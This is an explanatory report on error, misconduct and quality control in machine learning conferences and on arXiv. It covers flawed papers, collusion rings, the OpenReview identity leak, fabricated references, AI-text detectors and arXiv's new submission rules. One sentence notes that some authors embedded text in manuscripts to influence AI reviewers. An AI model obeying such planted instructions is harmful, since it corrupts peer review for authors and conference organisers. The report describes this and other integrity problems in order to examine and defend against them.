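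Most of these mistakes are minor. For example, one paper gives the number of optimisation steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others are serious. An ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control uses a bound that does not apply to the kind of policy it studies, which invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. Bianchi and colleagues constructed a counterexample to a theorem in an ICLR 2021 paper. Reviewers passed both papers, as one would expect from the experiment in which only one review in 79 found an inserted flaw.

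The percentages of papers with substantive mistakes are rough because judgments differ about which mistakes are serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, GPT-5 classified 76 as substantive and the human checkers 86, but both classified only 62 as substantive.

The average number of reported mistakes rose from 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS 2021 to 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, and from 4.1 at ICLR 2018 to 5.2 at ICLR 2025. Longer files could explain some of this, because NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main PDF in 2024–2025. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS check on only the first ten pages and still found an increase. But newer papers may fit more formulas and experiments into the same space. Also, 60 papers are too few to show whether false alarms were equally common in every year. Mistakes have probably become more frequent, but the size of the increase is uncertain.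 Authors may have submitted papers with more mistakes, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers became less careful.

The study also does not show whether review filters out errors, because it includes no rejected papers. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so researchers could run the checker on both accepted and rejected papers. At less than 50 cents per paper, checking 5,000 papers would cost less than $2,500, plus the time to verify a sample by hand. Researchers would need to compare the originally submitted versions, because accepted papers go through more revision.

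### Leakage and failed reproductions

Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-5 not to comment on experimental design, so their count probably leaves out many flawed experiments. One common flaw is data leakage, in which information from a model's test data gets into its training, so the model scores better than it would on new data. In a 2023 survey, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected cases of leakage from 17 fields, affecting hundreds of papers. The survey shows how easily leakage gets past reviewers, but it does not give a rate for NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, because those fields mostly apply machine learning to other subjects, such as medicine and political science.

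Conferences have tried to prevent such problems by adding checklists and encouraging authors to release code, though code makes mistakes easier to find only if someone runs it. When NeurIPS introduced both measures in 2019, the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters, according to the organisers' report.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) gives people a reason to check published papers. Joelle Pineau started it at ICLR 2018, and participants in the early rounds chose a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported the results. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes how the organisers gradually added rewards for this work, such as publication in TMLR from 2023 and a separate conference in 2025. Because participants choose the papers, the results can't be used to estimate how many papers fail to reproduce. Students might pick well-known papers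 with working code, while an expert might pick one she already doubts.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, could make it practical to check all of a conference's papers. ICML 2026 Agent Repro's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) invited people to try this between 15 July and 2 August 2026. Participants directed an agent to test the individual claims of an ICML paper and published a log of its work, which an automated judge checked. Even with a good judge, a failed attempt might mean only that the agent ran the experiment badly.

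### What happens when a published paper is wrong

Journals can publish a correction or retract a paper against its authors' wishes. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the large machine learning conferences generally can do neither, because they have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no standard way to attach a correction. This leaves any action to the authors, who rarely withdraw a paper even when they admit a mistake.

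Nobody seems to have published a count of retractions at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) analyses 46,087 retractions, but none of the ten publishers produces the proceedings of these conferences. Two of them, IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), publish many other computer science conferences. ACM has a formal policy on withdrawals, corrections and retractions, so such a policy is possible for conference papers.

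After an independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references, it became obvious that there was no agreed procedure for handling them. *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, describes a debate among computer scientists over whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

Uncorrected mistakes can spread to later studies. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a formula from a 2020 OpenAI paper on training language models with human feedback. It measures how much a model's output changes when people generate several answers and keep the best one. Other studies relied on the formula, but researchers later showed that it gives only an upper limit, not the exact value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no one who has checked whether this changes the original results.

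Critics often publish where few readers will see their work. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal, that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. Other critiques appeared only as preprints, blog posts or comments on OpenReview, including critiques of two papers that won outstanding paper awards at ICML, in 2022 and 2023. Critics of the 2022 paper argued that its privacy method was no better than a simple baseline and that its proof assumed more than it established. One critic disputed that the 2023 paper was new.

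These examples show that serious disputes can go unresolved, but not how often this happens. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the examples and were themselves the critics in some of the disputes.

### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track with its own review criteria. A submission would have to make a rigorous case against something important in an influential paper, and the criticised authors would take part in the review. The conference would link accepted critiques to the original papers. NeurIPS published the proposal in its 2025 position paper track, which does not imply that it endorsed the idea.

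Good refutations can already get into the main track. A critique of experimental methods in reinforcement learning won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that reviewers often don't care about the earlier paper or have ties to its authors. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. The problem would be hard to measure without knowing how many good refutations reviewers reject.

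A refutations track might also attract petty or hostile submissions. The proposed rules exclude complaints about minor details and attacks on people, but rival groups would still have a new way to damage each other's reputations.

Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite one whose authors had to revise their claims after finding errors in their own experiments. To reduce such errors, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest stricter review and several rounds of discussion with the original authors. This would take more time from expert reviewers, who are already scarce. Unless reviewing were much more reliable than in the main track, many decisions would still depend on chance, and readers might take an unlucky rejection of a sound critique as proof that the original paper was right.

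As of early October 2026, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR showed no sign of having adopted the proposal. The nearest thing is the reproducibility challenge, which NeurIPS has made an official track for its December 2026 meeting. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, NeurIPS invites both failed and successful reproductions. TMLR must accept each paper first, which avoids the rush of a conference deadline. The papers will not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

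This track covers less than Schaeffer and colleagues want. Submissions must focus mainly on reproducibility, so a critique of a paper's conclusions but not its results may not qualify. NeurIPS has not said it will link failed reproductions to the original papers. It also limits the track to studies of papers published in 2025 or later, which excludes Doc2Vec, the 2020 formula and both disputed ICML award winners.

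## Case reports: collusion, leaked identities and fabricated content

The trials and later records mostly concern people who reviewed in good faith. But some authors and reviewers cheat, and others submit papers they have barely checked. Nobody can randomise cheating, so most evidence of it comes from cases that organisers or outsiders happened to uncover.

### Collusion between authors and reviewers

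In a collusion ring, authors secretly agree to review each other's work and give high scores regardless of the papers' quality. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, drew attention to the practice in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. According to Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’*, he did so after three conferences in 2019 found evidence of it. Many other researchers then contacted him about similar behaviour elsewhere in computer science. He did not name the AI conference whose ring he described, so outsiders can't tell how many papers the ring got accepted.

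One dishonest reviewer can make a large difference. An ICML reviewer who gives a paper 6 when she thinks it deserves 3 raises the average of four reviews by 0.75 points. In 2026, that was slightly more than the standard deviation of papers' average scores, so it would lift a typical paper into roughly the top seventh. ICML accepted more than a quarter of papers that year. An area chair may discount a score that stands out, but has less reason to if a second colluder gives a similar score.

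According to the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, a small number of reviewers have bid deceptively in past years. The handbook forbids authors to cooperate secretly with reviewers or chairs. It also forbids false declarations of conflicts of interest, which an author could use to exclude a critical reviewer. NeurIPS can reject all of a colluder's current papers, remove the person from the reviewing system, and inform other conferences and the person's employer. The program chairs must hear the accused first, but they have little time and their decision is final. This procedure is harsh given that the evidence can be ambiguous, since two specialists in a small field may bid on each other's papers every year without colluding.

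ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also bans fake identities and invented publication records, and ICML may give the names of offenders to other conferences that ask. Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers through their manuscripts, which ICML and NeurIPS forbid.

Conferences can also make collusion harder without accusing anyone. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) studies how to assign papers so that no group of reviewers forms a closed loop, in which each reviews the next one's paper and the last reviews the first one's. This prevents the simplest exchange of favours within one conference, but not favours returned at another. It also prevents honest experts from reviewing each other's papers, even when they would have done it well.

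Another defence is to assign reviewers partly at random. If the software caps each reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper at 50%, two colluders who want each other's papers will both succeed at most about a quarter of the time, assuming the draws are independent. But the best honest reviewer for a paper also won't get it at least half the time. If only three people in the pool can follow a paper's proof, it will get at most 1.5 of them on average. The cap is less effective against a large ring, because at least one member is still likely to get the paper.

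NeurIPS made a similar tradeoff in 2025 when it relied less on reviewers' bids. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common collusion is, and no conference has published an estimate.

### The OpenReview leak of November 2025

Double-blind review depends on OpenReview keeping names secret. On the morning of 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, about 45% of the total, and the file was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers.

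ICLR soon heard of authors and reviewers attempting to collude. It also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. Some people had reportedly known about the bug since 11 November, so the pressure could have begun at any point in the discussion period.

The organisers considered starting again with new reviewers and ACs, but decided that the extra work would be unreasonable and would disrupt other conferences. They froze the discussion, gave every paper to a new AC and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion began. The new ACs read the original reviews and whatever discussion had taken place, and tried to work out how it would have ended. ICLR put them in groups of three for advice on hard cases and gave them until 6 January to finish. ICLR banned the person who had spread the names. It later banned members of its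 community who had joined in, and it rejected their papers.

Restoring the scores removed honest changes along with dishonest ones. An author who had spent two weeks persuading a reviewer that a proof was correct could lose the resulting increase in score. The new area chair could still read the exchange, but had to guess what the reviewer's final score would have been.

In its retrospective, ICLR says that acceptance followed reviewers' opinions much as it had in earlier years, and takes this as a sign that the approach worked. This is some evidence that the new ACs as a group did not behave strangely. It is little evidence about individual papers, because a conference can keep its usual standards overall and still accept a different set of papers, as the two NeurIPS committees did in 2021. To find out how many decisions the leak changed, ICLR would need to know what the original ACs would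 have decided.

The same bug did much less harm at ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviews for computational linguistics conferences on OpenReview. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that almost all reviews were final when the leak happened, so it could have influenced only a few late ones. At ICLR, reviewers could still change their scores, so people had a reason to pressure them.

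### References to papers that do not exist

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found invented references in at least 53 of them. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 of these references. One names "John Doe and Jane Smith" as authors, and two give the first author as "Firstname Lastname". At least 13 of the 100 come from a single paper.

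Other entries are less clear. One cites a real paper but gets every author wrong. Another omits two real authors and adds one who had no part in the work. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that an author might have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference (*NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). It added that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper.

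The board is right about that, though its explanation fits a single garbled reference better than it fits 13 in one paper. An invented reference is good evidence that the authors did not check their bibliography, but weaker evidence about their proofs or experiments, which a different co-author may have handled carefully. Kyunghyun Cho, a well-known AI researcher at New York University, publicly apologised after a NeurIPS paper he co-authored turned out to contain fabricated references, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing*.

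GPTZero has a commercial interest in making the problem look serious, and its chief executive says that ICLR has hired the company to check future submissions. But readers can check most of these cases themselves by looking up the listed references. The cases show that invented references can get through three or more reviews, even though NeurIPS had told its 2025 reviewers to flag them.

ICLR 2026 searched every submission for invented references and desk-rejected each paper in which it confirmed one, though authors could appeal. Its software often raised false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people checked each flagged paper. The 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) didn't find such references until it checked the final versions of accepted papers. It rejected more than 100 papers that cited non-existent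 work, and their authors had to go through the normal resubmission process.

ACL's rule is easy to apply, but it gives a paper with one invented reference the same penalty as a paper with a dozen. Maxim Topaz, who led a Columbia University audit of references in science and engineering papers, argues that editors should treat the two differently. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026) reports that 27 of the 619 affected papers in the audit contained more than a third of all the fabricated references. Editors could reasonably respond to a single bad reference with a correction and a warning, and examine the whole paper closely if it has five or more.

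Checking papers before review would avoid most of these late rejections. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that one large scan with its own checker cost about four cents per paper. At that price, NeurIPS could have scanned all 21,575 of its 2025 submissions for less than $900.

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examines 5,514 references from AI survey papers, 939 of which an automated check had marked as untraceable. About 79% of the 939 were flagged because the software misread the reference, and 16% because of broken links. Only 5%, or about 48 references, had no close match in the databases. A conference that rejected papers based on these flags alone would mostly punish authors for the software's mistakes.

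Invented results are worse than invented references and usually much harder to spot. *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs* (Shah, 2026) found some by searching for manuscripts that admit to them. It lists 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 and 10 arXiv papers that contain such admissions or unfilled placeholders. One submission contains the note "All values are simulated placeholder results and should be replaced by actual experimental outputs," and similar notes appear with five of its tables.

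Shah points out that these notes don't show whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to mislead anyone. Someone might have added the real numbers and forgotten to delete the note. ICLR had not yet released its reviews when he wrote, so the cases also don't show whether reviewers would notice.

### Screening for AI-written papers

ICLR let authors use LLMs in 2026 but required them to disclose it, and threatened to desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. It ran detectors for LLM-written text on submissions and passed the results to area chairs. Because detectors make mistakes, it punished authors only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

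The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track, for papers that argue for a view, relied much more on a detector. Its rules allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes to the text. NeurIPS (2026) announced that the track would desk-reject 178 of its 969 submissions (18.4%). Authors had until 15 June to show that another 123 submissions had followed the rules.

The chairs used Pangram, the detector that researchers also ran on ICML and ICLR reviews. Pangram divides a paper into passages, called windows, and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 75%, and a paper's score is the share of its windows that it flags. A paper can therefore score 100% even if AI didn't write every word, because Pangram can flag a window that is only partly AI-generated.

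With long windows, a few AI-written sentences could get a whole page flagged, so the chairs shortened the windows from the default 250–350 words to about 100. This greatly changed the result at the top of the scale.

| Pangram score | Default windows | Windows of about 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 70.5% of papers | 62.3% of papers |
| 90% or more | 42.7% | 12.7% |
| 100% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

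Shorter windows give the detector less text to analyze at a time, so it also misses more AI-written text. The chairs tested both settings on ten papers that ChatGPT had written. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored 90% or more with the shorter ones.

The chairs rejected 77 papers for scores of at least 90%. They rejected 79 more with scores of at least 80% because of other evidence about the authors, such as several solo-authored submissions or another rejected paper. The other 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or declared nothing. The 123 papers whose authors could respond scored between 80% and 90%. So two papers with the same score could be treated differently, with only one getting a chance to respond, because of what else their authors had submitted.

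Most of the 178 rejected papers probably did break the rule. Earlier audits put Pangram's false-positive rate below 0.1%, or about one paper in a track of this size. The chairs also ran it on 159 papers from a 2022 conference that predated ChatGPT, and none scored even 50%, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%. But that test didn't cover papers whose authors wrote every sentence and then had an LLM polish all of them, which the rules allowed within limits. The chairs tested permitted kinds of editing on passages from only ten papers. Pangram flagged none, but with so few passages the true rate could be as high as about 30%. The few papers rejected by mistake were likely heavily edited, perhaps because their authors were writing in a second language.

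A separate argument is about whether AI-written text is a good reason to reject a paper at all. Jessica (2026), in *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, describes the rejected papers as ones that Pangram found to be fully AI-generated, which overstates the rule the chairs applied. Her main point does not depend on it. She divides authors into those who think and write for themselves, those who let AI do much of both (type B), and those who have their own ideas but let AI write them up (type C). If the detector almost never flags human writing and nearly always flags AI writing, the chance that a flagged paper comes from a type B author is roughly

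*p*(B) / (*p*(B) + *p*(C))

where *p* is each type's share of all authors. If 40% of authors are type B and 20% are type C, the chance is two thirds. Jessica supposes that rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one. Rejection is then worthwhile only if the chance is above two thirds, so this example is exactly on the border. If type C authors make up 25% instead, the chance falls to 62% and a conference should not reject on the flag alone.

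The shares are guesses, as Jessica says, and small changes in them change the answer. The model also doesn't quite match the decision the chairs faced on this track. Their rules banned AI writing even when the ideas were the author's own, so rejecting a type C author was enforcement, not an error. The chairs defend the ban by saying that reviewers can't tell the two types apart and that authors should have to prove which they are. That is fair to reviewers, who did not ask for the extra work, but harder on an author who had a good idea and kept no drafts.

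### AI-generated papers that reached reviewers

Peer review faces a stricter test when an AI system does the research as well as the writing. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it before publication. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference. They take preliminary work and reject far fewer papers, so one success in three attempts does not suggest a similar rate in the main track.

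Two later attempts to publish AI-generated papers in *IEEE Access*, a broad engineering journal, failed. HeadTopics' *AI生成論文のIEEE Access投稿失敗と科学プロセスの変革* describes how a person with no expertise in AI produced the first paper using more than 20 LLM prompts. The journal's automated checks found invented references. For the second paper, a system of four AI agents called FARS planned the study, ran the experiments and wrote the text within a day. The journal objected that most of the paper's references were preprints, and its figures contained random dots and meaningless labels.

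These failures don't show that reviewers can recognise bad AI research, since the journal's main complaints concerned the references.

The main conferences have probably already accepted papers with mostly AI-generated text. According to NeurIPS, Pangram classed about 1% of the papers accepted at ICLR 2026, or around 50 papers, as AI-generated. Nobody knows whether AI also did the research, and some authors may have run every experiment themselves and used an LLM only to write the paper.

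### From cases to rates

One documented case shows that a failure can happen, and a few justify a low-effort precaution such as an automatic reference check. They don't show how common the failure is, partly because careless people are easier to catch. For example, "Firstname Lastname" in a bibliography is easier to spot than a plausible invented name. ICML's hidden-mark check was also more likely to catch careless reviewers. The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. Shah says there seem to be more papers like his 30 on arXiv, but he had no time to verify them.

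To estimate how common a failure is, researchers have to check every paper in a defined group or a random sample of it. Invented references are the only failure in this section that several teams have measured this way, and their estimates differ widely.

| Audit | Papers checked | What counts | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | At least one confirmed invented reference | 1.1% |
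| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | At least two likely invented references | About 5% |
| Columbia University | Computer science and AI, January 2023 to March 2026 | At least one untraceable reference with a DOI | 0.11% |

The highest figure is about 45 times the lowest, but the audits measured different things. The Columbia team checked only references with a DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign, and many machine learning references don't have one. Its sample also begins in 2023, when the problem was rarer. Shmatko and colleagues say they found hundreds of invented references and published 100 confirmed ones, so their 53 papers are a minimum. Russinovich and colleagues exclude ordinary slips such as a wrong year, but count likely cases as well as confirmed ones. The true share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with invented references is probably between 1% and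 several per cent.

The audits agree more closely on the trend. The Columbia team found that the share of affected papers across all its fields rose from 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) checked every paper from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Most of these papers were from 2025, and half were from the most recent conference.

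Outsiders can't audit collusion in the same way, because bids and reviewers' names are confidential. The conferences have those records and could publish how many cases they investigate and confirm each year. The totals would omit undetected rings, but they would be more informative than the handbook's "small number".

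## What arXiv checks, and how preprints find readers

Ten of the manuscripts in which Shah found admissions of missing or simulated results were on arXiv, where anyone could read and cite them without waiting for peer review. arXiv's volunteer moderators check submissions only briefly. They now receive twice as many as two years ago, and arXiv has tightened its rules five times in a year. A paper's readership on the site depends partly on factors that have little to do with its quality, such as its place in the daily list.

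### From upload to announcement

Someone who posts in a subject area for the first time needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the field. Jones (2026) reports that an email address at a university or research institute was enough until 21 January 2026, and that people who have already posted in the same section are exempt from the change. According to *Math Endorsement*, a mathematics account may still qualify automatically if its holder has an institutional address and has claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author posted.

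Endorsers must have written a certain number of recent arXiv papers in the area. arXiv asks them to know the applicant or look at the paper, and to refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but it doesn't expect them to read the paper closely. They gain nothing by endorsing a stranger, and arXiv can take away their right to endorse. Monperrus, who gets many requests and says that generative AI has brought more, has published a three-step test for applicants, which starts with sending him a verified LinkedIn profile.

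The author then uploads the paper. arXiv does not accept scanned pages, and its software checks for signs of problems, including unchecked LLM-written text. Since 11 February 2026, every paper has also needed a full English version, partly because moderators can't assess papers in languages they can't read (Physics Today, 2026).

Next, the paper goes to volunteer moderators with a doctorate or equivalent in their field. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, they make quick checks, and if a submission looks acceptable, they do nothing and arXiv posts it. Being on arXiv therefore means that nobody objected to the paper, which is weaker than a recommendation.

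If a moderator objects, the mildest outcome is reclassification, in which arXiv moves the paper to a more suitable category or removes it from an additional one. A moderator or the software can also put a paper on hold for a closer look. *Why is my submission on Hold?* says authors may ask about a paper after 48 hours.

arXiv can also decline the paper. It may do so because the work is a course project or a research proposal, needs a lot of revision, or contains plagiarised or falsified material. The policy also allows moderators to decline work that lacks originality, novelty or significance, which are questions that conference reviewers spend hours on. A quick check can settle only the obvious cases.

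arXiv doesn't certify results, so its moderators don't check proofs, rerun experiments or give authors feedback. They may decline a paper even if a journal has accepted it.

Authors can appeal a moderation decision through arXiv's support site. Staff pass the appeal to an appellate moderator, who considers the paper and the original decision. *Appealing a moderation decision* warns that this may take some time. The result is final and comes without an explanation. In some cases arXiv won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

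### How much the moderators have to check

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and a record 40,363 in September 2026, according to its own figures in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). In September 2026 it also received almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five submissions.

Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports 270,685 submissions from January to September, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. That is about 30,000 a month. September's total of about 40,000 was a third higher, perhaps partly because of ICLR's deadline that month. Xataka puts the number of moderators at 150 to 300. If that is right, each had between 135 and 270 submissions to look at in September, on top of a normal job.

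*Article statistics for 2025* counts the computer science papers that arXiv listed, not all those it received. The total was 136,823, plus 15,395 that authors had filed mainly under another subject. The monthly count went from 8,432 in January to a high of 13,732 in October, then fell to 10,905 in December.

Gault (2026) writes that computer science submissions sextupled in two years, which can't be right unless other subjects shrank a lot. arXiv's total rose by about 19,800. Even if computer science accounted for all of that, a sixfold rise would mean it started from no more than 4,000 submissions in September 2024, and arXiv listed more than twice that number four months later. The Insider (2026) attributes the sixfold rise to cs.AI, the artificial intelligence category within computer science, which is much more plausible.

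Rejections are harder to quantify. Singh (2025) describes a graph by arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, in which the rejection rate rises from 2023 to September 2025. In July 2026 arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that rejections had increased and holds had increased faster, but the interview includes no percentages.

The share of rejected papers that are good would matter even more. If moderators wrongly declined 1% of September's submissions, they would turn away about 400 good papers. arXiv could estimate how often moderators disagree by sending a small random sample of submissions to two moderators independently, as NeurIPS did with its committees.

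### Five new rules in twelve months

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | Surveys and position papers in computer science need proof of peer review |
| 21 January 2026 | An institutional email address no longer counts as an endorsement |
| 11 February 2026 | Every paper needs an English version |
| May 2026 | Authors risk a one-year suspension for unchecked LLM text |
| 1 October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month |

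The first rule covers position papers and surveys, which summarise other people's research. Under *Attention Authors*, arXiv's announcement, arXiv's computer science section considers these papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Researchers can still post ordinary research papers before review. Some people thought the rule applied to all computer science papers, and 404 Media had to correct its story on that point.

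arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of an old policy. It had never promised to take surveys or position papers, but moderators let in some that were of academic interest and came from known researchers. That was manageable when there were few of them. By late 2025, according to the announcement as 404 Media quotes it, arXiv was getting hundreds of surveys a month, many of them "little more than annotated bibliographies".

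The May rule also concerns enforcement. Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced it on X, as 404 Media reported at the time. arXiv suspends authors only if it has what Sigurðsson calls "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a chatbot's instruction to fill in the real numbers. Normally, all co-authors who agreed to be on the paper share the blame. After the one-year suspension, arXiv may require an author to submit only peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

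This standard of proof is much safer for honest authors than a high score on an AI-text detector, though it will again mostly catch careless people. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts like the rule but doubt that arXiv can police it at scale. At the four cents per paper that Russinovich and colleagues paid for their reference checker, arXiv could have scanned all of September's submissions for about $1,600. Confirming each flag by hand would cost more, and many flags would be false alarms.

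The October limit applies in every subject. A person may submit up to two papers per calendar month, including any that arXiv rejects, and have up to three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many poor papers and take up far too much of the moderators' time, so other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

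If he is right, a cap is a sensible remedy because it doesn't affect anyone who writes a paper every few weeks. But the Insider notes that a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so a group of five can still submit ten papers a month by taking turns.

### Relief for moderators, barriers for newcomers

Avasthi (2026) argues that with rules like these arXiv is becoming a journal by accident. In her view, the amount of science that enters the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. (She discloses that Claude organised the first draft of her post from her complaints and ideas.)

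Avasthi describes the bottleneck accurately, but the cap didn't create it. As long as arXiv moderates submissions, somebody has to look at each paper, and without a cap the people who submit the most papers take up the most of that time. The number of papers is also a poor measure of the amount of science. arXiv complains of authors who split a single study into several thin articles, and they could submit half as many papers and still report all their results. Avasthi is more convincing about researchers who produce sound results quickly with AI tools, because a flat limit treats them the same as spammers.

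For newcomers, the January rule is probably the most serious obstacle. An unaffiliated researcher has always needed an endorser, but now a doctoral student whose supervisor doesn't post on arXiv may need one too. The easiest way to get an endorsement is to know someone who can give one. Conferences don't require an endorser for a first paper with a qualified author. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher describes disclosing a disability, asking arXiv for an accommodation, and being told that it could not make exceptions. The researcher suggests a provisional route in which arXiv's own staff would decide on papers without an endorser. This would be fairer to isolated authors, but it would return work to the staff the rule was meant to relieve.

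The letter is one side's account of one case. Judging the rule would require arXiv to publish how many first-time authors it had before and after January, and how many of those who failed to find an endorser later published the same work elsewhere. A fall in first-time authors would not be enough evidence on its own, since the rule is supposed to keep some of them out.

The October 2025 rule is awkward for conceptual work, including much writing on AI alignment. A paper might define a new kind of failure and explain why a popular training method could produce it, without reporting any experiments. A moderator has to decide quickly whether this is a research paper, which can go up that week, or a position paper, which must first go through several months of conference review. Work with a theorem or a table of results is easier to classify as research, even if the conceptual paper's argument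 is more useful.

But when arXiv accepted position papers at its discretion, a known researcher's paper had a better chance than an unknown one's, whereas an unknown author can earn a conference acceptance. Authors can also post conceptual work elsewhere, such as on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. Stanford's library, on its Stanford Digital Repository page, offers to host the papers arXiv now turns away, though only for Stanford authors. The open letter's author used Zenodo, a public repository. Authors who post elsewhere lose arXiv's audience and standing, which matter more now that some people in AI treat an arXiv paper as an achievement in itself, as Times Higher Education reports.

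arXiv exists so that researchers can share work before peer review, yet it now relies on peer review to admit surveys and position papers, to reinstate some suspended authors, and to hear some appeals. It thereby takes on the faults of that review. An author whose position paper a conference rejects through bad luck must also stay off arXiv until another venue accepts it. Previously she could have posted it and let readers judge. arXiv also sends more papers to conferences that already lack reviewers, so part of the saving to its moderators is a cost to somebody else.

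### Position in the daily list

In October 2025 arXiv listed nearly 600 new computer science papers per working day. Reading each title and abstract for one minute would take nearly ten hours a day, so people rely on other signals to choose what to read.

A paper's place in arXiv's list of new papers may affect how many readers it finds. arXiv announces papers in batches and, at least in the years researchers have studied, listed them in order of submission, so an author who submitted just after the daily deadline could be first in the next batch. In 2009, Asif-ul Haque and Paul Ginsparg studied the consequences in three areas of physics and found that papers in first place went on to get far more citations. Some authors had aimed for that place, possibly with their best papers, so Haque and Ginsparg also looked separately at papers that seemed to have landed there by accident.

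| Area of physics | Extra median citations for all papers in first place | For papers there by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 83% | 44% |
| High-energy theory | 50% | 38% |
| High-energy phenomenology | 100% | 71% |

If the papers that reached the top by accident were no better than average, the last column measures the effect of being seen first, and the difference between the columns comes from authors promoting good work. On that assumption, exposure explains between about half and three quarters of the advantage. Early downloads also suggest an exposure effect, since the accidental papers had medians 44% to 53% higher than papers further down.

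A year later, Haque and Ginsparg found that in the two high-energy areas, papers at the very end of the list also did better than those in the middle. This pattern is consistent with readers skimming from either end, and is hard to explain by the papers' quality alone.

The accidental papers were not a random sample, because the time of day people submit may be related to who they are. The readers were also physicists, whose lists were short enough to finish. In machine learning the effect could be weaker, because fewer people read the list, or stronger, because hardly anyone finishes it. arXiv could find out by shuffling the list separately for each reader, which would also be fairer to authors in inconvenient time zones.

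### Accounts that pick papers

Many machine learning researchers find papers through social media. *Tweets to Citations* (Iain Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 8,000 papers shared between December 2018 and October 2023 by two popular X accounts, those of Aran Komatsuzaki and a curator known as AK. The study matched these papers with similar ones that the accounts had not shared. The shared papers had a median citation count two to three times as high.

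The ratio of two or three reflects both the effect of exposure and the curators' skill at choosing papers that people will want to read. AK may notice a striking demonstration, a famous laboratory or early excitement among other researchers, and matching on things like topic and venue won't remove those differences. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the ratio comes from exposure, or that a post from one of these accounts doubles a paper's citations.

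In 2024, Trevor Branch and colleagues, a group of life scientists with large Twitter followings, published a randomised trial of whether tweeting about articles increases their downloads and citations. They repeatedly took five articles from the same journal and month, tweeted about one chosen at random, and kept the other four for comparison. Tweeted articles got 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads immediately afterwards. Three years later they had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, but neither difference was statistically significant.

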